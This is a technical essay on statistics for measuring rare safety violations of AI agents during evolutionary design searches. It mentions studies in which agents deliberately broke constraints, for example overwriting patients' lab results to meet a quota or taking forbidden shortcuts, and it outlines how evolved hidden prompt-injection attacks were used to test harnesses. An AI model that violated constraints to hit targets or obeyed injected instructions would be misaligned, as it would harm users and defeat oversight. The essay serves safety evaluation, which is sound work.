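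Agents can share a cause of failure. If all 60 variants use the same file-deletion routine in the same way, their 1,200 clean trials put a 95% upper bound of 0.25% on the rate of violations it causes. But if the latest edit adds a new deletion routine, those trials provide no evidence about it. Suppose each variant carries one new edit, and one edit in 20 adds a fault that causes violations in 10% of trials. There would still be a 7% chance of seeing no violations in any of the 60 variants' trials. The next variant would then have an average violation rate of at least 0.5%, six times the fully pooled estimate of 0.083%, and a faulty one would have a rate of at least 10%.

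A surrogate can have separate terms for the shared code and for each edit, but its prediction for an untested edit then comes from the prior.

Even rewording a task may change how often an agent behaves unsafely. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents 40 workplace scenarios in two wordings, one that described a performance target and one that demanded it, with the same tools and files. In one scenario, an agent overwrote 25 patients' laboratory results to meet a recruitment quota. With the demanding wording, the share of runs with intentional violations rose from 27.5% to 45.0% for gpt-oss-120b but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% for GPT-5.5. With 40 runs per wording, either change could be due to chance, but a surrogate that treated the two prompts as equivalent would be making a strong assumption.

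### Graded danger scores

A search can also replace the yes-or-no record of violations with a *graded danger score*, such as the severity of the harm, the number of near misses or the distance from a limit. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) notes that collision counts cannot rank driving runs that had no collisions, but measures of how close the cars came to colliding can. For language-model agents, *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) explores less likely responses as well as the most likely and gives each prompt a safety score. This exposed unsafe prompts that a single run had labelled safe.

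Measuring a variant's distance from a safety limit can take far fewer trials than counting violations. Suppose the distance follows a bell curve and a violation occurs when it falls below zero. Violation rates of 1% and 0.1% then correspond to average distances of 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, telling these averages apart takes 7.85 × 2 / 0.76², or about 27 trials per variant, instead of 1,060.

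That calculation assumes violations are the extreme end of ordinary behaviour. If an agent deletes the wrong files only when the disk is full, its distance from the limit in normal runs is unrelated to the fault. A mutation could double the average distance without changing the violation rate.

Severity scores often save fewer trials because safe runs all score zero. The index in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of robot tests, works this way:

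average severity index = probability of an unsafe run × average severity of unsafe runs

If 1% of runs are unsafe and their average severity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the index drops by three quarters with no change in the violation rate.

Severity and violation rate can also rank agents differently. Li and colleagues' judges scored each run from 0 to 5 and counted 3 or more as a violation. GPT-5.5 had a higher violation rate than Llama-4-Maverick (21.2% against 16.2%) but a lower average severity (0.71 against 1.68). Violations can account for at most 0.81 of Llama's average (16.2% of 5), so more than half of it came from lesser faults such as negligence. The difference in violation rates is small enough to be chance, but a search that selected on severity would choose GPT-5.5 by a wide margin.

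Minimum distance can also be a misleading surrogate for collisions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) added a filter to simulated cars that replaced risky actions with safer ones. It used a score based on closeness to other vehicles because collisions are rare in short simulations. The filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. In the traffic conditions with reported distances, the closeness score improved on all four driving tasks but the minimum distance shrank on each, so a search that selected for larger minimum distances would have rejected the filter.

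*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) gives an example of a graded score that worked well. A simulated robot arm had to reach past two pillars, and its controller received no information about their size or current position. One reward penalised only collisions with the pillars, while another also penalised coming within 80 mm of them. Hao trained 30 controllers with each reward.

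| | Collision penalty only | With closeness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum clearance | 9.6 mm | 47.9 mm |
| Safe successes, pillars as in training (30 mm radius) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Safe successes, larger pillars (55 mm radius) | 9.5% | 89.4% |

With the training pillars, the rates of safe success were too close to tell the two rewards apart, but clearance already differed fivefold. Making the collision penalty 50 times larger was a poor substitute for the closeness penalty, because only two of ten controllers then succeeded safely at least half the time with the largest pillars. The closeness penalty made paths about 19% longer. It also suited this danger unusually well, since extra clearance protects directly against a larger pillar.

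Hao used reinforcement learning, but graded scores can also help evolutionary search. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) evolved programs to solve visual puzzles and found that replacing a graded score with a count of exact matches lowered the success rate, even though the count took less compute and so allowed more generations. The graded score measured task performance, and a wrong program that scored well would still fail the final test, which required an exact answer.

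A danger score needs a similar check against real violations. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), near-miss measures reliably rank the severity of traffic situations but do not reliably estimate absolute crash risk, since countless encounters within 1.5 seconds of a collision end safely. The check is easiest early in a search, while violations are still common enough to count. Its result may not hold later, because selection removes the violations that the score predicts and leaves those it misses.

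## Measuring failures too rare to wait for

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials takes an average of 10,000 trials to appear, which is two and a half times the running example's budget. *Importance sampling* shortens the wait by making failures more common during the test and then correcting the result for that change. *Multilevel splitting* shortens it by dividing the path to failure into a series of steps, each less rare than the failure itself.

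### Testing where failures are common

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files only when the disk is almost full. The disk is almost full in 0.1% of real tasks, and in those tasks the agent deletes the wrong files 10% of the time, so its violation rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who nearly fills the disk before every trial will see a violation in about one trial in ten, and can multiply that 10% by 0.001 to estimate the rate in real use.

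The multiplier is called a *weight*, and the general formulas are:

weight = probability of the case in real use / probability of the case in the test

estimated rate = sum of the weights of the trials with a violation / number of trials

If a case is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each violation on it counts as a thousandth of a violation. The estimate is right on average however the test cases are chosen, as long as every case that could cause a violation has some chance of being included.

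With 1,000 full-disk trials, the tester should see about 100 violations. The standard error of the measured share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, which is 9.5% of the share. Ordinary testing would need about 1.1 million trials to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same relative error.

In this ideal case, the tester knows which condition causes the violations, can create it at will, and knows how common it is. But if disks are actually almost full in 0.2% of tasks, the true violation rate is twice the estimate, and more full-disk trials won't reveal the error.

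### How uneven weights spoil the estimate

Suppose the agent also has another fault, which deletes the wrong files in 1 of every 10,000 tasks with ordinary disks. The true violation rate is now 2 in 10,000, but a test that always fills the disk still gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

The obvious fix is to include some ordinary disks. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 trials use full disks and 100 use ordinary ones. Each full-disk trial has a weight of 0.001 / 0.9, or about 0.0011. Each ordinary trial has a weight of 0.999 / 0.1, or about 10, because ordinary disks are ten times rarer in the test than in real use.

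The chance that at least one of the 100 ordinary trials shows a violation is about 1%. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. When a violation occurs on an ordinary disk, it adds 10/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 1%, or 50 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate, although no single test gives an estimate close to it.

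The usual error bar doesn't reveal the problem, because in 99% of tests all the violations have the same small weight and the calculated error is only about 10% of the estimate. Using ordinary disks in half of the trials would keep every weight at or below 2 and prevent the very large overestimates, but the test would still have only a 5% chance of detecting the other fault.

### Splitting one rare failure into several steps

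Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to know the dangerous conditions in advance. It needs a graded score that rises as a failure gets closer, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to the score that counts as a failure:

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

Four steps that each have a probability of one in ten multiply to 1 in 10,000. A typical version works like this:

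1. Run 1,000 random cases and score each one.
2. Keep the 100 highest scorers, and make the lowest score among them the next level.
3. Make 900 new cases by slightly altering the kept ones. Reject any alteration that scores below the level, and favour alterations that are common in real use.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the cases are failures.
5. Multiply the shares from all the steps.

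Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 this way takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 trials. If the cases at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the rate, and ordinary testing would need about 280,000 trials for the same precision. In practice the error is larger because many of the new cases closely resemble one another.

The saving depends on how well the graded score tracks progress towards real violations. If an agent behaves perfectly until the disk is almost full and then deletes files, there may be no intermediate level.

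### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Importance sampling has the opposite difficulty, because someone must identify the dangerous cases while failures are still too rare to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, identified them using weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails more often early in training, and they expected its later failures to occur in similar situations. They trained a neural network on those earlier runs to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

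One of their two test domains was a driving simulator, where a failure was hitting a wall and the starting condition was the shape of the track. In the other, a simulated human body had to stay standing. A failure was a fall, and the starting condition was the body's pose.

To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions at random, kept each with probability √f, where f was its predicted risk, and weighted the results to correct for this selection. The square root gives the most precise estimate when chance also affects what happens after the start. If one track is four times as likely to cause a crash as another equally common track, the riskier track should get twice as many trials.

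| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the estimates in the last two rows had to fall within the range 95% of the time. Finding a failure had a median saving of 198-fold for driving and about 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Estimating the rate saved much less, 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to cover all the ways an agent can fail, while a search can stop at the first failure.

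The humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, but random testing would need more than 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. A developer could therefore test the agent for as many episodes as it trained and still wrongly conclude that it never falls.

Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After random testing, 36 had never failed, so the tester could only pick one of them at random. With the predictor, the weak versions soon failed, and the selected version was more than three times as reliable as a random pick from those 36. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

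The method has the same weakness as the full-disk test. If the predictor rates a dangerous situation as low-risk, the test rarely includes it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Learning from weaker agents gives some protection, since they fail more often and so raise the predictor's estimates of risk, but it doesn't help if the final agent fails in a new way. A tester can also run random tests alongside those chosen with the predictor, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

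An evolutionary search also produces weaker agents related to the one being tested. DarwinX's starting agent often took forbidden shortcuts, and a predictor trained on its runs could guide the tests of its descendants. But the driving and humanoid predictors learned from 150,000 and 200,000 episodes respectively, while the running example has 4,000 trials with about 22 violations, which is probably too few to learn much from.

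### Rare outputs from random prompts

More recent work applies these techniques to language models, where chance can affect both the prompt and the response. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied only chance in the prompt. Their models had one, two or four layers and always produced the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The inputs were random strings of eight types, such as English words or fragments of computer code. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would come next.

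For each type of input and each model, they chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples but allowed each method only about 65,000 model calls, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target token.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together. The remaining two extrapolated from the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. The better one split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

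Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The separate-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. But importance sampling must find at least one input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling would have the same problem with an agent that fails only on a very specific trigger.

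Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a form of multilevel splitting to the same models and tokens. Their score was the gap between the target token and the strongest competing token, and they altered the activations instead of the text. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias but more scatter from token to token.

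Which method came out best depended on the penalty for errors. The main measure in the earlier study penalised an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton handled the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates relative to overestimates. With nearly equal penalties, splitting was best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the recombination method did better than splitting because its estimates were biased upward.

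When deciding whether to release one agent, overestimating its rate of unsafe behaviour is safer than underestimating it. In a search, a bias that multiplies every variant's rate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, but errors that differ between variants can change it. The study measured how much errors differed between tokens within one model, so it doesn't show which method would rank variants best. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a probability of 1 in a billion produces only about four hits in 4.3 billion samples.

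### Harmful responses to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how responses to a fixed prompt vary. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it complied harmfully at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

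To measure these rates with fewer samples, they made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its activations that suppressed refusals. They then sampled responses from the unsafe copy and gave each harmful one the weight

weight = probability of the response from the original model / probability from the unsafe copy

A very unsafe copy produces many harmful responses, but the original model might rarely write them, so the weights become uneven. The team limited this unevenness by blending the copy with the original and by letting the copy write only the beginning of each response. They chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

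The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest at these low rates because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only about one harmful response, and the team left out requests for which the reference was zero.

They found that Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more after 1,000 samples. A search that tests each variant briefly could therefore select the model that is worse over a long deployment. Harmless-looking rewording also greatly changed how often models responded harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. The highest of 25 estimates is prone to the winner's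 curse, but ordinary sampling of the riskiest rewordings broadly confirmed the estimates.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the team tested it only on single responses without a separate reasoning stage. An agent's run has many steps, and the run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose each step's weight typically varies by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, independently of the others. After 50 steps, the product will typically vary by a factor of 1.5^√50, or about 18, so a few runs would dominate the estimate.

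### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

A deployed model may receive millions of prompts, and much of the risk can come from the few that are most likely to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment would be from a much smaller test. They measured each test prompt's probability p of producing the bad behaviour, then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values:

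−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n

Here p is the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds, and the constants c and d come from the fit. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under the formula it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 should exceed about 2%.

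The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 prompts asking Claude models about dangerous substances to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to data from all the prompts.

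Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which the model's token probabilities give exactly. A smaller experiment counted useful instructions in repeated responses, and its average error was a factor of about 1.5. When rates are measured from repeated responses, the winner's curse also inflates the ten highest.

The forecast assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. It requires at least ten prompts with measurable failure rates, so it can't be made from twenty trials with no failures.

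### Splitting without access to the model's internals

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used multilevel splitting on models that they could only prompt. They studied two failures with natural graded scores: responses of 20,000 tokens or more, and responses that repeated themselves almost endlessly. They made each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small helper model, so that small changes to the numbers gave related prompts.

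The tests covered ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with between 200 and 3,700 runs per estimate. The estimated rates ranged from 100% for Phi-4-reasoning down to about 1 in 4,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lower limit of 6,000 tokens and medium reasoning effort. In four configurations, the team compared the average of five estimates with ordinary sampling, and all four averages fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. The team did not check rates much lower than those.

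Changing the source of the prompts changed some estimates about a hundredfold. Qwen3.8-27B had a repetition rate of 5.0% with prompts built from one helper model and 0.09% with prompts built from another. Its rate was close to a Nemotron model's (5.7%) on the first set, but seven times lower than that model's on the second. The prompts are nearly random strings of tokens, so neither figure estimates how often real users would see the behaviour. A comparison between variants needs one fixed source of prompts, and its result may hold only for that source.

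### Hard cases inside an evolutionary search

Most of these studies estimate rates for a fixed set of models. An evolutionary search keeps producing new variants, so each batch of hard cases comes from agents that the search may already have replaced.

Testing variants on cases chosen because one of them fails makes that one look worse than the others. Suppose a parent and its child each fail on 1% of cases, and half of the parent's failures are also failures for the child. A tester collects 50 cases on which the parent fails and runs both variants on them. The parent fails all 50 and the child fails about 25, so the child seems twice as safe although their failure rates are equal. Reweighting the cases can't correct this, because cases on which only the child fails had no chance of being included.

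A fairer test draws hard cases from many variants, adds ordinary cases, and tests every variant on the same set. The weights depend only on how the tester chose the cases, so the same weights work for every variant. A mutation that introduces a new fault still causes the same problem as with ordinary disks, because the few ordinary cases that could reveal the fault have large weights.

Variants also adapt to hard cases that stay the same. Uesato and colleagues replayed the poses from which the humanoid had fallen during training. This typically found a new fall within about 10,000 episodes, faster than random testing. But one of the five agents didn't fall from any of the old poses, although it could still fall from others. Drawing new cases from the same dangerous conditions prevents variants from passing by handling only the old cases, but it doesn't reveal dangers that arise under other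 conditions.

Full splitting estimates are realistic only for a few finalists. An estimate with 3,700 trials would use almost the whole budget of 4,000 on one variant. Estimating all 200 variants this way would take 740,000 trials, or about $4.4 million at $6 each. Even with 750 episodes per variant, the number that gave a rough estimate in the driving simulator, the budget would cover only five variants.

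Finding a single failure takes far fewer trials. At five per variant, as in the driving simulator, 1,000 trials would be enough to search all 200 variants. But if every variant has a rare fault, a good search will find a failure in each, and discarding variants at the first failure would leave none.

Knowing which condition triggers violations makes it possible to compare variants with far fewer trials. Suppose that in the running example violations happen only when the disk is almost full, which is the case in 1% of tasks. A variant with a 1% violation rate then violates in every full-disk trial, and one with a 0.1% rate violates in a tenth of them. Over 20 full-disk trials, the first would violate 20 times and the second about twice, so the original budget would sort all 200 variants almost perfectly. The same number of ordinary trials left about 180 variants tied.

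### Tests that evolve with the agents

A test set can also evolve. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses to resist malicious instructions hidden in the emails, web pages and documents that an agent reads. As the harnesses improved, fewer of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, so the search had less information about what to fix.

The team therefore ran another search over the attacks. It started from cases where a good harness had completed the user's task and resisted the attack. A language model then rewrote the hidden instructions, and the search kept a new attack only if it succeeded while the agent still completed the user's task. The team used the evolved attacks as extra tests for the next round of harnesses.

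Of 82 such attacks that the team found on the AgentDyn benchmark, 43 also succeeded against all four of the other harnesses they tried. This transfer reduces the bias from testing variants on one another's failures, though the other 39 attacks each failed against at least one of those harnesses.

To test whether the evolved attacks helped, the team continued the search twice from the same saved state, once with them and once without, generating 128 new harnesses each time. The two searches produced 37 and 38 harnesses useful enough to keep. Four harnesses from the search with evolved attacks let through at most 32 of the benchmark's 560 attacks, compared with one from the search without them.

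Wang and colleagues also report a larger gap among harnesses at least as useful as their selected one, where the best let through 17 attacks when the search used evolved attacks and 146 when it didn't. But the selected harness came from the search with evolved attacks, so that search set the usefulness threshold for both. An equal number of attacks written by fixed rules also led to a harness that let through 3.0% of the benchmark's attacks, although the harness from the evolved attacks was more useful. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from having new tests.

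The benchmark's attacks guided selection throughout, so the final score of 3.0% is subject to the winner's curse and doesn't measure the violation rate in real use. The evolved attacks can't be used to estimate that rate either, because weighting them would require knowing how often real attackers would write them, which nobody knows.

Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, since a new variant may fail more often only because the tests have become harder. A fair comparison requires running the older variants on the new attacks too. With 82 new attacks and the running example's 200 variants, testing each variant once on each attack would take 16,400 trials, about four times the entire budget.

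## Robust objectives and the trade-off between safety and task score

Even with a well-measured violation rate, a search needs two more things to choose which variant to keep: an *objective*, which turns the results of many trials into a ranking, and a way to weigh safety against the task score. Objectives based on averages, worst cases or limits can rank the same variants differently, and all of them are hard to measure when violations are rare.

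### What a robust search can select for

*Robust optimisation* is the search for designs that keep working when conditions change. In their 2007 survey, Hans-Georg Beyer and Bernhard Sendhoff distinguish four kinds of uncertainty: changes in operating conditions, imprecision in the design itself, errors in measuring its output, and doubt about whether it meets its constraints. For an agent, rewording a request changes the operating conditions, and updating the language model behind the harness changes the design.

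The simplest robust objective is the average score under varied conditions. Suppose one gait covers 12 metres a minute on a dry floor but falls and scores 0 on a wet one, while another covers 9 metres a minute on both. A search on dry floors picks the first gait, but a search that weights dry and wet floors equally picks the second, because it averages 9 metres a minute and the first averages 6. For violations, this average is the violation rate over the chosen conditions. Running 20 wordings of a request once each takes as many runs as running one wording 20 times, and covers more of the conditions the agent will meet.

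Other objectives concentrate on bad outcomes. Suppose agent A causes $100 of damage in 2% of its runs, and agent B causes $5,000 of damage in 0.1%.

| Objective (lower is better) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage | $2 | $5 |
| Worst case | $100 | $5,000 |
| 99th percentile of damage | $100 | $0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of runs | $100 | $500 |
| Chance of any damage | 2% | 0.1% |

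The 99th percentile of damage is a *quantile*, the level that 99% of runs do not exceed. The mean of the worst 1% is the *conditional value at risk*. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of damage, for example to at most 1% of runs. Agent A is better on average, in the worst case and on conditional value at risk, but agent B is better on the quantile and is the only one to meet the 1% limit. B gets a perfect score on the quantile because it does damage in fewer than one run in a hundred, and it would get the same score however large that damage was. A selection rule can also impose a quantile objective by accident, as when truncation in Goschin and colleagues' dice game rewarded a high percentile.

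If every violation counts the same, the two tail measures add little to the violation rate. The 99th percentile is zero for any violation rate below 1%, so it doesn't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.9%. Conditional value at risk is 100 times the violation rate until that rate reaches 1%, and is constant above that. Below 1%, it ranks variants exactly as the violation rate does and takes just as many trials to measure.

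Conditional value at risk is more useful when harm has degrees, but estimating it requires trials from the tail. On average, 20 trials include 0.2 trials from the worst 1%, and 82% of the time they include none. Collecting ten such trials for one variant takes about 1,000 trials, a quarter of the running example's budget. With only 20 results, a program that averages the worst 1% can only return the single worst result. If scores follow a bell curve, that result is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, while the true mean of the worst 1% is 2.67 below it, so the variant looks safer than it is.

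The worst observed result also depends on the number of trials. On the same bell curve, it averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean after 5 trials and 3.04 after 500. Ranking variants by their worst result therefore favours those tested less, as ranking by raw violation rate does.

Checking a chance constraint by counting takes 299 clean trials for a 1% limit. A tester can sometimes replace the counting with a calculation if the variant has a measurable safety margin, and a violation means that the margin falls to zero or below. Let m be the average margin and s its standard deviation. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution:

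violation rate ≤ s² / (s² + m²)

For a margin that averages five standard deviations, this gives an upper limit of 3.8%. If the margin followed a bell curve, the rate would be less than one in a million. The limit is much larger because it has to hold whatever the shape of the tail. The larger figure can be the right one for an agent that behaves well until the disk fills up, because its margins fall into two separate groups.

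### Ranking by an upper bound on the violation rate

Ranking variants by the 95% upper bound on their violation rates keeps under-tested ones out of first place, but it also penalises new variants. If every child gets 20 trials, its bound can't fall below 13.9%, so it can never replace an incumbent with more than 20 trials and no violations. Even an incumbent with a poor record, such as 10 violations in 1,000 trials, has a bound of about 1.7%. A child with a true violation rate of 0.1% needs 175 clean trials to get below that. Those trials cost about $1,050, and the child has an 84% chance of completing them without a violation. A search that stops testing after 20 trials will reject this child and keep breeding from a parent whose observed violation rate is ten times the child's true rate.

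One solution is to use different bounds on the rate of unsafe behaviour for different decisions. A variant with no observed unsafe behaviour has a lower bound of zero, so a search that uses the lower bound to decide what to test next does not penalise new variants for having had few tests. It can then use the upper bound to choose which variant to release.

When all variants have had the same number of trials, using the upper bound instead of the observed failure rate doesn't change their safety ranking. In the running example, the 180 or so variants with clean records all have a bound of 13.9%. This is a 95% confidence bound for a single variant chosen before testing. A simple correction gives 95% confidence for whichever of the 200 variants is selected by allowing each one an error probability of 0.05/200, which raises the bound after 20 clean trials to 34%.

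### Weighted sums, limits and Pareto selection

Most searches also have a task score to consider, and they usually combine it with safety in one of three ways. A *weighted sum* subtracts a penalty from the task score:

total = task score − w × violation rate

A *hard limit* rejects every variant whose violation rate exceeds a set value, then ranks the rest by task score. *Pareto selection* does not require a weight or a limit. It keeps the *Pareto front*, which is the set of variants that no other variant dominates. One variant *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

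One agent takes a shortcut, completes 63% of its tasks and has a violation rate of 1%. Another is more careful, completes 60% and has a violation rate of 0.1%. The table assumes exact task scores and a weight of 10, so each percentage point of violations carries a ten-point penalty.

| Rule | With exact violation rates | With 20 safety trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Careful agent wins, 59 to 53 | Shortcut wins 82% of the time |
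| Limit of 0.5% | Shortcut rejected | Shortcut passes 82% of the time |
| Pareto selection | Keeps both | Shortcut dominates 82% of the time |

The three rules behave differently when violation rates are known exactly, but almost identically with 20 trials, because they all choose the higher task score when neither agent has a recorded violation. With 200 trials each, the shortcut agent wins about 19% of the time under the weighted sum and dominates about as often under Pareto selection. It still meets the 0.5% limit 40% of the time, because one violation in 200 trials is a measured rate of exactly 0.5%.

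Raising the weight doesn't help, because the weight has no effect until a test shows a violation. A single violation raises the measured rate by 5 percentage points, and the resulting penalty equals 50 points of task score, more than any likely improvement could offset. The careful agent also receives this penalty in 2% of tests. A weight of 100 would make the penalty ten times as large, and the shortcut would still win 82% of the time.

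Weights matter more when the safety score is graded, as in the experiments in *MOAE*, which score the risk in each run from 0 to 1. When a weighted sum gave task success, orderly tool use and safety equal weight, the average task score was 0.792 and the average risk was 0.207. Giving safety half of the weight lowered the risk to 0.142 and the task score to 0.742. Giving task success half of the weight instead raised the risk to 0.236 and the task score to 0.814.

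A hard limit has a different weakness, which is that it often passes variants whose violations are rare. After 20 trials, the measured violation rate is either zero or at least 5%, so any limit below 5% allows no violations. Even this rule rejects a variant with a true violation rate of 1% only 18% of the time. Evolution also gives a rejected design more chances to pass. If the search produces two nearly identical children, each with a true violation rate of 1%, at least one passes 97% of the time.

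Pareto selection on safety and task score tends, in effect, to select on task score alone. If the two are unrelated, the variant with the highest task score in the running example has a clean safety record about 90% of the time. It then dominates all the others, barring an exact tie, and is the only variant left on the Pareto front.

With noise that rarely produces ties, the opposite happens and the front fills up with lucky variants. Suppose K variants are identical but have independent noisy scores. With two objectives, the average number on the front is

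1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

If the variants are sorted by one score from best to worst, the variant in position i is on the front only if its other score is the best so far, which has probability 1/i. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of variants on the front. For 200 identical variants it is about 6, and with three objectives it is about 18. Those 18 variants differ only in luck, but a designer might think they represent 18 different compromises.

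### Making the front more reliable

One remedy is to discard a variant only if another one *probably* dominates it. If the errors on the objectives are independent, the probability of dominance is the product of the probabilities of being better on each objective. Suppose the two agents above each have 20 task trials and 20 clean safety trials. If the shortcut agent scores 63% on the task and the other scores 60%, the probability that the shortcut agent is truly better at the task is about 58%. The probability that it is safer is 50%, because the safety records are equal. The probability that it dominates is therefore about 29%, so a search that requires 95% keeps both agents.

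This protects the careful agent, but it also protects almost every other agent. As long as the safety records are tied, the probability of dominance can't exceed 50%, so the search discards no agents. It needs more trials before it can choose among them.

The search can run those trials on the front alone. Suppose the budget in the running example allows 10 safety trials of each of the 200 variants, then 200 trials of each of 10 finalists. If the finalists are chosen at random from the variants with clean records, about 48% of them will be 1% variants. Among the finalists that also pass the second test, that share falls to about 13%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the re-test. The re-test can only remove false members of the front, not restore a safer variant that the search has already deleted, so the search should also store the variants just behind the front.

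Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, go further and try to make the variants themselves more consistent. They describe archives full of lucky entries as "illusory". Their method, ARIA, takes a finished archive of the MAP-Elites kind and treats each variant as follows:

1. Re-test the variant several times and find the cell that contains its average behaviour.
2. Make many slightly altered copies and run each copy once.
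3. Rank copies that land in the cell above those that miss it. Inside the cell, a higher score ranks first. Outside it, a smaller distance from the centre ranks first.
4. Move the variant's settings towards those of the higher-ranked copies, and return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

ARIA then fills the empty cells, starting each time from a variant in a neighbouring cell. Grillotti and colleagues tested it on a standard optimisation problem and two simulated robot tasks. They report that it improved the quality and coverage of any given archive by at least 50%.

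A safety version of ARIA could rank every run without a violation above every run with one. But ARIA can learn which changes make copies miss their cell only if enough copies do. If only one copy in 100 commits a violation, task scores alone determine the order of the other 99, and that order will determine where the settings move. The method also requires numerical settings, so it can't adjust a prompt or a set of tools directly.

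### Searches that score safety

Several recent agent searches include safety in selection. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves coding agents that have to write secure programs. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) evolves the safeguards around an agent that uses tools. *MOAE* evolves a separate short set of instructions for each user request.

| Search | What the safety score measures | Trials per variant | Repeat testing |
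|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Harness | Share of programs that block a known attack | 28 or 30 tasks | Reported results average three runs |
| SHE | Unsafe behaviour, with and without attacks | 180 | Two runs of each case |
| MOAE | Influence of untrusted text on the agent | 1 | Three repeats of the whole search on a subset |

AgentBreeder, by Rosser and Foerster, is an earlier search of this kind that evolves the code connecting several AI agents. *MOAE* classifies AgentBreeder's archive as quality-diversity, the family that includes MAP-Elites, so a design with a lucky safety score could keep its place there, as lucky gaits did in the robot archives.

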